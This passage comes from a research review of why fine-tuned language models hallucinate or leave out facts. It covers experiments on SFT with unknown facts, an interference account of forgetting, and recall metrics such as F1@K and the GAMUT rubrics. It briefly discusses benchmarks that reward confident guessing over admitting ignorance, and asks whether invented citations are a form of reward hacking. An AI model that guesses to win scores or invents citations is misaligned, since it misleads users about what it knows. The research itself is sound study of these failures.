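| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known training facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
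|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in training | n/a | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training the attention layers alone preserved the old facts, but only because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without teaching it new facts.

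For developers who want a model to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on the whole set, adding a term to the loss that grows as its next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, within 1.5 points, and held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak. Several standard methods of restricting how far the weights could move worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%.

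Lists of isolated facts are not normal SFT data, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with answers. They measured answer quality by how often a judge model preferred the answers to reference answers, and measured factual accuracy on a separate set of held-out questions.

| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred | Held-out facts right at the end | Change from the start |
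|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | n/a |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that ordinary SFT ended 7.4 points below the peak of 86.9%, the best accuracy reached in any of the runs. Accuracy fell only 2.6 points from its level before ordinary SFT, and the other 4.8 points were a gain that ordinary SFT did not keep. Even 2.6 points may overstate the loss in practice, because the factual scores come from the end of training, while the preference scores come from the fourth epoch, the best place to stop. On realistic data, the effect is real but small.

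All these figures are based on Kaplan and colleagues' narrow definition of a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If a model never knew when a minor painter was born and invents a date after fine-tuning, the definition excludes that error. Users would certainly call it a hallucination, and for obscure subjects such inventions may well outnumber forgotten facts.

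### Copied behaviour, limited capacity or interference?

The oldest explanation for these errors is behaviour cloning, which John Schulman and others proposed before anyone had run the experiments. SFT rewards the model for answering every training question, whether or not it knows the fact, so the model may learn a general habit of stating things it does not know. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation, and took the spread of errors to unrelated kinds of question as support for it.

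Kaplan and colleagues compare this explanation with two alternatives. Under the capacity account, a model has limited room for facts, and new ones push out old ones. Under the interference account, the model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so a change meant for one fact also affects the others.

To separate the three explanations, the researchers taught the model which countries a set of made-up places belonged to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were copying a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do equal harm, since it knew nothing about either. If it were running out of capacity, both should do more harm as their number grew. The form of the name should matter only if the cause is interference.

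The model learned all the invented facts in every condition, but its accuracy on real places depended heavily on the form of the invented names. Accuracy fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 with a million random identifiers. In a further test with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues varied how closely the invented places resembled real cities by replacing parts of the invented names with random characters. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities.

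| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, and each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$ in the model's output. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

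$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first product determines which answer the step favours, and the second measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece, because the two cities have similar representations. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once these pushes add up to more than its original preference for Italy. Facts should survive longest when the model originally preferred the correct answer by a wide margin.

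The theory ranks the conditions correctly but does not predict the size of the loss. Under the theory, harm grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. If the similarities in the table measured overlap, a million random identifiers would do far more damage than 10,000 name-like places, but they did less. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is a background similarity that the model gives to all place names. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

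The test is strong evidence against the capacity account and the simplest form of behaviour cloning, but it does not rule out a subtler form. A model might learn to answer without knowledge only on questions that resemble its unknown training questions, and random identifiers resemble nothing a user would ask about. The graded results are also consistent with this version. So is a study by Kang and colleagues (2024), cited by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that a fine-tuned model's responses to questions it cannot answer mimic the responses paired with the unknown examples in its training. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on facts the model used to know, so they did not measure invented answers to questions it never could answer, which are the errors that behaviour cloning best explains.

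Dang and colleagues found that after a model learned unknown facts, it attended less to the name of the person in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. This drop in attention accompanied the errors, and both spread more to questions that shared wording with the unknown training examples than to questions with similar meaning. *PRISM* (2026) describes a related result by Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts led to plausible generic answers even when the model had encoded the right fact. A model that neglects the name can still identify from the other words that the answer should be a university, and will supply a likely one.

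This is compatible with interference, since both involve losing what distinguishes one subject from another. It also suggests that the facts are often still in the weights. Dang and colleagues undid much of the damage by adding a small amount of known material near the end of training, which restored attention to the names but would not have brought back facts that had been erased.

### Do unknown facts cause errors in long answers?

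A short answer is either known or unknown to the model, but an example answer of several paragraphs usually contains both known and unknown claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore sorted the claims separately. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each example answer into atomic claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim, a stronger model writes five questions that the claim would answer. The base model answers each question twice, and the stronger model judges whether each answer agrees with the claim, contradicts it, or is unrelated to it.

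A claim counts as known if the base model's answers agree with it on at least two of the five questions and contradict it on no more than two. Suppose the claim is that James Lind tested treatments for scurvy in 1747. If the base model gives that date for three of the questions and another date for one, the claim counts as known and is kept. If it gives the right date once and wrong dates for the other four, the claim is removed. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

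Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 answers written by volunteers and used the result to fine-tune Qwen 3 4B, a small base model. About 79% of the claims that needed knowledge counted as known. They then asked the model for 500 biographies and descriptions of 500 other things from a test called WildHalu. Factual precision on biographies was 56.2%, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT on the original answers. The model also refused 252 times instead of 4, and the total number of supported claims was about half as large, at 2,561 instead of 5,061. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model made things up. These refusals are useful, but they raise precision without making any biography more accurate.

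Their most direct test varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. Every version used the same prompts and had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. For comparison, the last row shows ordinary SFT, which used the original answers.

| Known claims in training | Biographies: supported share | Supported claims | Refusals | WildHalu: supported share | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
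| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 | 84.7% | 5,418 | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 | 78.7% | 5,806 | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 | 79.0% | 4,458 | 22 |
| About 79% (ordinary SFT) | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |

On biographies, the supported share fell by 12.3 points when the training answers went from all known claims to half, but by only 0.4 points when they went from half to none. On WildHalu, the second step raised it slightly. If errors grew linearly with the share of unknown claims in the training answers, the two steps would have had about the same effect. This does not contradict the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found, because theirs concerned facts that the model had learned after many epochs, and Becker and colleagues did not track how many of the unknown claims their model learned. But the result does rule out a simple rule for developers, such as a fixed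 drop in points for every tenth of unknown material. It also differs from the curve that Dang and colleagues found, where the first unknown facts had little effect and the last ones had the most.

Ordinary SFT fits the known-share explanation even less well. About 79% of its training claims were known, so its precision should fall between the top two rows, yet it was the lowest of all. One likely reason is that its biographies were longer, since precision tends to drop as a biography goes on. Judging by the figures, the ordinary model made about 28 checkable claims per biography, against 19 for the model trained only on unknown claims. The ordinary training set also lacked the 302 added refusals. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that length also varied within their test, where the training answers averaged 16.5 claims at 100% known and 12.6 at 0%.

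All three versions of the training included the same number of refusals, but the model declined 214 biographies when it had known every claim in the training answers, and only 4 when the answers were full of claims it didn't know. In the first case, the examples consistently showed it stating what it knew and declining the rest. In the second, the refusals no longer matched any difference in the model's knowledge, and it learned to answer nearly everything. Behaviour cloning predicts this result, and interference between similar facts does not obviously explain it.

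The short-answer experiment supports the same conclusion. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model's accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with longer training. It answered only 59% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that answered everything.

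Refusals account for only part of the improvement in long answers. Becker and colleagues also tested UNIT, an earlier method by Wu and colleagues (2025), which deletes claims from the training answers when the base model gives them a low probability. On biographies, UNIT raised precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. The model refused three times and made almost the same number of supported claims (5,043) as with ordinary SFT, but roughly six fewer unsupported claims per biography. This is the best evidence that unfamiliar claims in SFT data cause errors in long answers, though it comes from a comparison of whole methods on small models, and the filter may have changed other things about the training answers.

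Another method in the comparison, FLAME, had the base model write the training answers so that they would stay within its knowledge. This did not help, and precision on biographies was 34.0%. A base model's answers contain mistakes, and training on them may reinforce those mistakes.

### Errors that fine-tuning inherits

The main objection to blaming SFT is that many of the errors were there already. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pre-training makes some false statements unavoidable for a base model, even if its training text contains no mistakes. The reason is that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. They turn the base model into a true-or-false classifier by accepting any plausible statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false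 and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching real frequencies. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small. For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, nothing distinguishes the true date from the others, so the classifier can do little better than chance and most of the dates the model produces will be wrong.

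A model is nearly as likely to get a fact wrong when it appears only once in the training text as when it never appears. The share of facts that appear once can also be used to estimate how many are missing. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, such as capital cities.

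Results from Gekhman and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Their base model did not know 36% of the facts before fine-tuning. After the best training they tried, it still answered 56% of the test questions wrongly. After the worst, 50 epochs on only unknown facts, it answered 74% wrongly. With the natural mixture of known and unknown facts, training for 50 epochs instead of stopping when accuracy peaked raised errors by only 1.7 percentage points. Most of the errors here came from gaps or weak spots left by pre-training.

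The theory cannot account for the differences found in the SFT experiments, however. Those comparisons started from the same base model, so the gaps in its knowledge were the same, and only the fine-tuning data or method changed. The bound also does not imply that a finished assistant must make errors, because a model can decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state a falsehood.

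Much of the tendency to invent or misuse citations seems to come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with later versions of the same models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The share of answers with an invented or misused citation rose steeply from the base model to the SFT model, then levelled off through later training. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Asking for citations raised the rate from 34% to 74% in the trained models but lowered it from 9% to below 1% in base models.

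The base models were not more careful. OLMo 2 13B, for example, gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers before SFT, compared with 54.9% after, so the base model had fewer chances to invent one. SFT taught the models to follow instructions even when they lacked the knowledge to do so properly. Naboulsi notes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the whole pattern.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training fails to remove the habit because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026),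 they tested the incentive on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score when errors cost a point, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
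| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their plain accuracy scores, so a developer who chooses between versions of a model by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

This shows that developers have a bad incentive, but not that the incentive produces the errors. The SFT loss contains no benchmark score, so grading cannot explain the differences between the fine-tuned models in the experiments above. OpenAI, where most of this work was done, acknowledges in its summary *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations can only affect errors through people's choices of data, methods and models, or through later training that rewards right answers and gives no credit for declining. Naboulsi similarly argues that showing rewards cause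 invented citations would require changing the reward during training and checking whether the citations change too.

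## How is missing content measured, and how much do models leave out?

Missing content is measured by factual recall, the share of the facts a complete answer should contain that the model's answer does contain. Recall is harder to measure than precision, which only requires checking the claims already in the answer. For recall, someone must first decide what a complete answer contains, and that decision can change the result a lot. On biographies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a recall of 47% if the standard is a target number of facts, and 5% if it is a list of facts from Wikipedia.

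Some questions have an undisputed list of correct answers. Five countries border Switzerland, so an answer that names four of them has a recall of 80%. *ListQA* (2026) collects 9,045 questions whose answers are lists. But there is no such list for "Why does scurvy make the gums bleed, and what cures it?" A complete answer surely mentions vitamin C and collagen, and it can probably leave out James Lind's scurvy experiments. The daily dose of vitamin C would matter to a nurse but perhaps not to a schoolchild.

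Without a list of what an answer should contain, an LLM judge may not notice what is missing. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tested fourteen language models on a similar task, in which they had to tell complete justifications from incomplete ones for decisions made under written rules, with no reference to compare them with. One of the judges, Llama 3.1 70B, recognised 98% of the complete justifications but caught only 11% of the incomplete ones, so it approved nearly everything. Explaining scurvy is a different task from justifying a decision, but a judge faces the same difficulty in both, because nothing in the text shows that something has been left out.

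### A target number of facts

The cheapest method does without a list and simply counts. If an answer makes $T$ claims, evidence supports $S$ of them, and a complete answer should have $K$ supported claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if no claim has support. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. It came with SAFE and its test set LongFact in 2024, and Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore.

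The ten-claim answer about scurvy, with seven supported claims, and the one-sentence answer with a single supported claim show what the formula does:

| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 10 | F1@10 | Recall, K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, seven supported | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 35% | 0.47 |
| One claim, supported | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 5% | 0.10 |

The one-sentence answer has the highest precision but scores badly on F1@K, whichever target the tester picks. The model that Amatya and colleagues trained with FAITH showed the same pattern. Its very brief biographies ranked first on precision but last on F1@K, with a recall of only 1.9%.

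The 47% recall for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comes from the same comparison, with a target of 20 supported claims per biography. The model averaged 12.0, which is 60% of the target, but its recall is lower because the formula caps each answer at 100%, so 30 supported claims about a famous person can't make up for having only two about an obscure one.

The weak point is the choice of $K$. Song and colleagues set it, for each kind of question, to the median number of claims in the answers of the models under test. A model's recall therefore depends on how much the other models wrote. Adding a few models that make many claims raises the median, and the recall of the other models can fall even though their answers haven't changed. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. That shift is much larger than the 0.013 by which the best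 model in their comparison of biographies led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting point for all the others. They fixed $K$ at 20 for biographies and 19 for more general questions, which makes their own scores comparable but is still a convention. The FactAlign paper, which introduced one of the training methods they tested, used a $K$ of 100. With that value, the ten-claim answer about scurvy has a recall of 7%.

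Jafari and colleagues object that models' behaviour can't show how many facts a good answer needs, since that depends on the question and on how much detail the person wants. A median also can't detect an omission that all the models share. If every model omits collagen, the target is one fact lower.

Counting true claims also doesn't measure whether they are relevant. An answer about scurvy could get full recall by making twenty true claims about Lind's naval career, even if it never mentioned vitamin C. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, the recall of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 47% to 43% on biographies and from 68% to 59% on general questions. The true drop is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

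### Reference facts and their importance

To measure missing content, a tester needs a list of the facts an answer should contain, and one source is an answer written by a person. *MAVIS* splits long Reddit comments into atomic facts and keeps the 86% that annotators consider relevant to the question. That leaves about three facts per question, and a model's answer scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each, depending on how fully it covers the fact. However, Reddit commenters can leave things out too, and a model gets no credit for a different but equally good explanation.

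Jafari and colleagues build the list from documents instead. They retrieve pages about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact. A language model extracts short factual statements from each passage, and software groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. An LLM judge then rates every remaining fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The ratings $r_k$ and $s_k$ of fact $f_k$ combine into an importance score:

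$$\text{imp}(f_k) = \alpha\,\frac{r_k - 1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s_k - 1}{4}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 in the standard version. Finally, the judge decides for each reference fact whether the answer covers it. The standard is strict. A reader who had only the answer should be confident that the fact is true, and an answer that is merely compatible with the fact doesn't count. Weighted recall is the covered share of the total importance:

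$$\text{Rec}^{w} = \frac{\sum_{k} \text{imp}(f_k)\,\mathbb{1}[f_k \text{ covered}]}{\sum_{k} \text{imp}(f_k)}$$

Suppose the list for the scurvy question has six facts, with these ratings:

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Vitamin C cures scurvy. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| The body needs vitamin C to make collagen. | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
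| Collagen holds the tissue of the gums together. | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| James Lind tested treatments for scurvy in 1747. | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

An answer that leaves out the two historical facts covers four of the six facts, so its unweighted recall is 67%. An answer that leaves out the cure and the role of collagen in the gums has the same unweighted recall. But weighted recall is 91% (7.25 out of 8) for the first answer and 56% (4.5 out of 8) for the second.

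The weights matter a lot because the extraction step is not limited to essential facts. Its instructions are to extract as many facts as possible and to favour "something unusual about the topic", which a good answer often leaves out. The two ratings also overlap more than the formula implies. Jafari and colleagues define salience as centrality to the topic, but they instruct the judge to rate how important a sentence is for answering the question, which is close to relevance.

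With this method, models cover a few very important facts better than the whole list. When Jafari and colleagues cut the list to one fact, recall was often higher if they chose that fact using both ratings than if they used relevance alone. They infer that models tend to produce a subject's most prominent fact first. For longer lists, relevance mattered more.

### Is precision really higher than recall?

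Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall, but their results support this for only two of the three kinds of prompt they tried. The figures below treat all reference facts as equally important. LongForm is a set of instructions that a language model wrote to match existing texts.

| Model | Biographies: precision / recall | LongFact: precision / recall | LongForm: precision / recall |
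|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 6.3% / 3.0% | 36.5% / 34.7% | 20.1% / 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 9.9% / 4.8% | 35.5% / 37.9% | 20.7% / 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

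On biographies and LongForm, precision is higher than recall for all six models. On LongFact, recall is higher for Mistral, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, by nearly 16 points for Gemini. The discussion in *Beyond Precision* misreports this part of the table. It states that GPT-4o-mini had the lowest precision and an F1 of 44.4%, but GPT-4o-mini had the highest precision, and 44.4% is Gemini's recall.

Even where the pattern holds, it's hard to interpret, because precision divides by the number of claims in the answer, while recall divides by the length of a list the tester wrote. Since models cover important facts better than minor ones, a tester could probably raise every recall figure in the table by cutting the least important facts from the lists. The LongFact lists were the shortest, with 7.4 facts on average, compared with 11.4 for biographies and 10.2 for LongForm, which may partly explain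 LongFact's higher recall.

The biography recall figures are low enough to raise doubts about the method. A recall of 5.0% on a list of about 11 facts means that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct typically covered about half a fact per biography, although each biography made around 36 claims. The documents that supply the reference facts are also used to check precision, so a bad search lowers both recall and precision. If the search returns a page about a different person with the same name, even a perfect biography would score poorly on both. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy documents distort recall.

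Longer answers improve recall, but only up to a point. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher, while its precision was ten points lower. Length may not fully explain these gaps, since the models may differ in other ways.

All six are instruct or chat models, which generally have more training than SFT alone, so these results don't establish how much of the omission began in SFT.

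### Rubrics with lists, steps and tiers

A plain list of reference facts treats every fact as something the answer ought to contain, even if some facts are more important than others. But for many questions, such as which foods prevent scurvy, a good answer gives several examples, and no single one is necessary. GAMUT, a test that Meta AI released in August 2026, has rubrics that can ask for several examples without requiring any particular one. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* describes how they work.

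The test has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. A typical question shows a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. For each question, the developers write a structured description of a good answer and then convert it by fixed rules into about 15 separate checks. The description can contain five kinds of item:

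| Item | What a good answer needs | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The fact | One |
| Required list | Every item on the list | One per item |
| Flexible list | Enough of the items, in any combination | A minimum number, plus credit for naming more |
| Process | Steps in a particular order | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | A connection or contrast between things | One for the related thing, plus one per aspect of the connection |

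Flexible lists are the most common structured item, appearing in 86% of the rubrics. Required lists appear in 49%, processes in 17% and relationships in 6%. Only 2% of the questions can be answered with single facts alone.

Each check also belongs to one of three tiers. "Answer-Critical" content is what a correct answer must contain, "Valuable" content noticeably improves it, and "Context" is useful background. For example, an Answer-Critical flexible list of seven foods rich in vitamin C becomes one Answer-Critical check for naming at least two of them and seven Valuable checks, one for each food. An answer that names only lemons and peppers meets the essential requirement but passes fewer Valuable checks than one that names all seven. Lists of more than seven items have checks for higher minimum numbers instead of checks for each item.

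Foods outside the list don't affect the score. This avoids unfairly penalizing an answer for mentioning guavas, which the rubric omits, but it also allows an answer to recommend white rice, which contains no vitamin C, without losing points.

### Four verdicts and a score

An LLM judge compares the answer with each check and gives one of four verdicts. The instructions to the judge include the example of a check that requires the plant name *Daviesia longifolia*:

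| Verdict | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Meets | The answer names *Daviesia longifolia*. | 1 |
| Partially meets | The answer calls it "a Daviesia species". | 0.5 |
| Missing | The answer does not identify the plant. | 0 |
| Contradicts | The answer calls it *Bossiaea ensata*. | −2 |

If a tier has $M$ checks met, $P$ partially met, $S$ missing and $C$ contradicted, its score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

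If an answer meets three checks, partially meets one and misses two, it scores $3.5/6 = 0.58$. If the answer gets one of the two missing facts wrong instead of leaving it out, the score drops to $(3 + 0.5 - 2)/(3 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 1.5/7 = 0.21$. The contradiction lowers the score this much because it subtracts two points and counts as two checks in the denominator.

This changes the incentive to guess. If the model in this example gets one of the missing facts right, its score rises by 0.17, from 0.58 to 0.75, but a wrong guess lowers it by 0.37. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the model has at least a 69% chance of being right. On the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, guessing raises the expected score if the model has any chance of being right.

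The final score is a weighted average of the tiers, with 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context. An answer with all the essential content and nothing else scores 60%. The weights are the same for every question, so a long list of minor background checks can't outweigh a few essential ones.

### How much do models leave out?

The best of the 14 models in GAMUT scored 58.7% and left out 29% of the content in the rubrics. The last column gives scores for a version without photos, in which each question names its subject.

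| Model | Score | Checks missing | Checks contradicted | Score without photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 32.6% | 5.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 43.2% | 4.9% | 53.8% |
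| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3% | 57.9% | 7.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.1% | 59.3% | 8.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7% | 50.7% | 11.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 65.1% | 7.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 68.3% | 8.3% | 17.7% |

Every model left out far more rubric facts than it contradicted, about seven times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that models fall short of a rubric more often by omission than by contradiction. However, the judge checks only for contradictions of facts in the rubric and doesn't count other false claims, so the ratio of omissions to all false claims may be lower.

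Some of the missing content is essential. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.9% on the Answer-Critical tier, 51.9% on Valuable and 45.1% on Context. Like the models in *Beyond Precision*, it did better on more important content, but it still lost over a third of the credit on the Answer-Critical tier.

Models with similar scores can have very different faults. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL 235B both score around 33%, about a point apart, but GPT-4o left out 54% of the content and contradicted 3%, while Qwen3-VL 235B left out 40% and contradicted 9%. Someone choosing a model for medical questions would want to know these rates as well as the score.

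Models leave out some content because they fail to recognise the object in the photo. A model that can't identify a car can't list that car's common faults. Naming the subject raised every model's score, by between 10 and 20 points for 11 of the 14. Omission on ordinary text questions is therefore probably below the 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though a score of 73.7% still leaves plenty of room for it. The developers describe the number of points lost to failed recognition as roughly constant across models. This is true of most, but GPT-4o gained 22 points and Claude Opus 4.8 only 7. Claude Opus 4.8 left out more than the older Claude Opus 4.6 when given photos, but scored higher because it contradicted half as many checks. The older model scored higher without photos.

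The developers also chose questions that need research across several web pages, so a model may never have learned some of the missing facts. The newest models compared are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, so later ones may leave out less. All 14 models are products with more training than SFT alone.

### Does the result depend on the judge?

Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned these scores and also came first, so the developers had two other models grade all the answers again. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking, with every score within 1.8 points of Gemini's. Gemini and Claude each gave their own answers almost the same score as the other did. On this evidence, Gemini did not come first by grading itself generously.

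The third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, was more lenient, scoring every model 4 to 11 points higher. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* reports that no judge favoured its own answers, but the published scores make this less clear for Qwen3-VL 235B. Its own score rose the most, by 11.0 points, which put it above GPT-4o. The smaller Qwen model had the second largest increase, 9.3 points. Leniency towards contradictions could also explain this pattern, since the two Qwen models had the highest contradiction rates and would benefit most from a judge that overlooked contradictions.

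Changing the judge also can't reveal a bias in the rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted every rubric, and a small in-house team revised the drafts. Web sources back 94% of the checks, which is good evidence that the facts are true but little evidence that they are the ones a complete answer needs. If Gemini models tend to favor the same facts when they write a rubric and when they answer a question, they would have an advantage under any judge. Gemini models took first, second and fourth place, which may only reflect broader knowledge. Rubrics drafted by a different company's model would help to test for this bias.

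## Why do fine-tuned models leave out content?

A fine-tuned model that leaves a fact out of an answer probably never stored the fact, stored it but cannot recall it from the question, or can recall it but has learned to write shorter or less detailed answers. Missing knowledge probably explains few of the strongest models' omissions on well-documented subjects. There is evidence for the other two explanations, but little of it comes from experiments in which researchers changed the fine-tuning and then counted the missing facts.

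### How to tell the explanations apart

If a model explains scurvy without mentioning collagen, a tester can ask about the missing fact directly, for example "Which protein does the body need vitamin C to make?" If the model answers wrongly, the tester next gives a stronger cue, such as the part of an encyclopedia article that leads up to the fact. If it answers correctly, the tester repeats the original question and asks for more detail.

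| Explanation | Direct question | Stronger cue | Original question, with a request for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored | Fails | Fails | Collagen still missing |
| Stored but not recalled | Often fails | Succeeds | Collagen often still missing |
| Learned brevity | Succeeds | Succeeds | Collagen appears |

Unless it was a lucky guess, a correct answer to the direct question rules out missing knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model omitted collagen because it had learned to be brief. The direct question mentions a protein, and the model may have needed that hint. It may also have recalled collagen without identifying it as relevant, which is closer to the lack of "knowledge awareness" that Lyu and colleagues propose. Adding collagen when asked for detail wouldn't show that SFT made the model brief either. To test that, a researcher has to change the training answers and see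 whether the omissions change too.

### What models store and what they can recall

Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig. They tested 13 models, ranging from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, all of which had training beyond the base stage.

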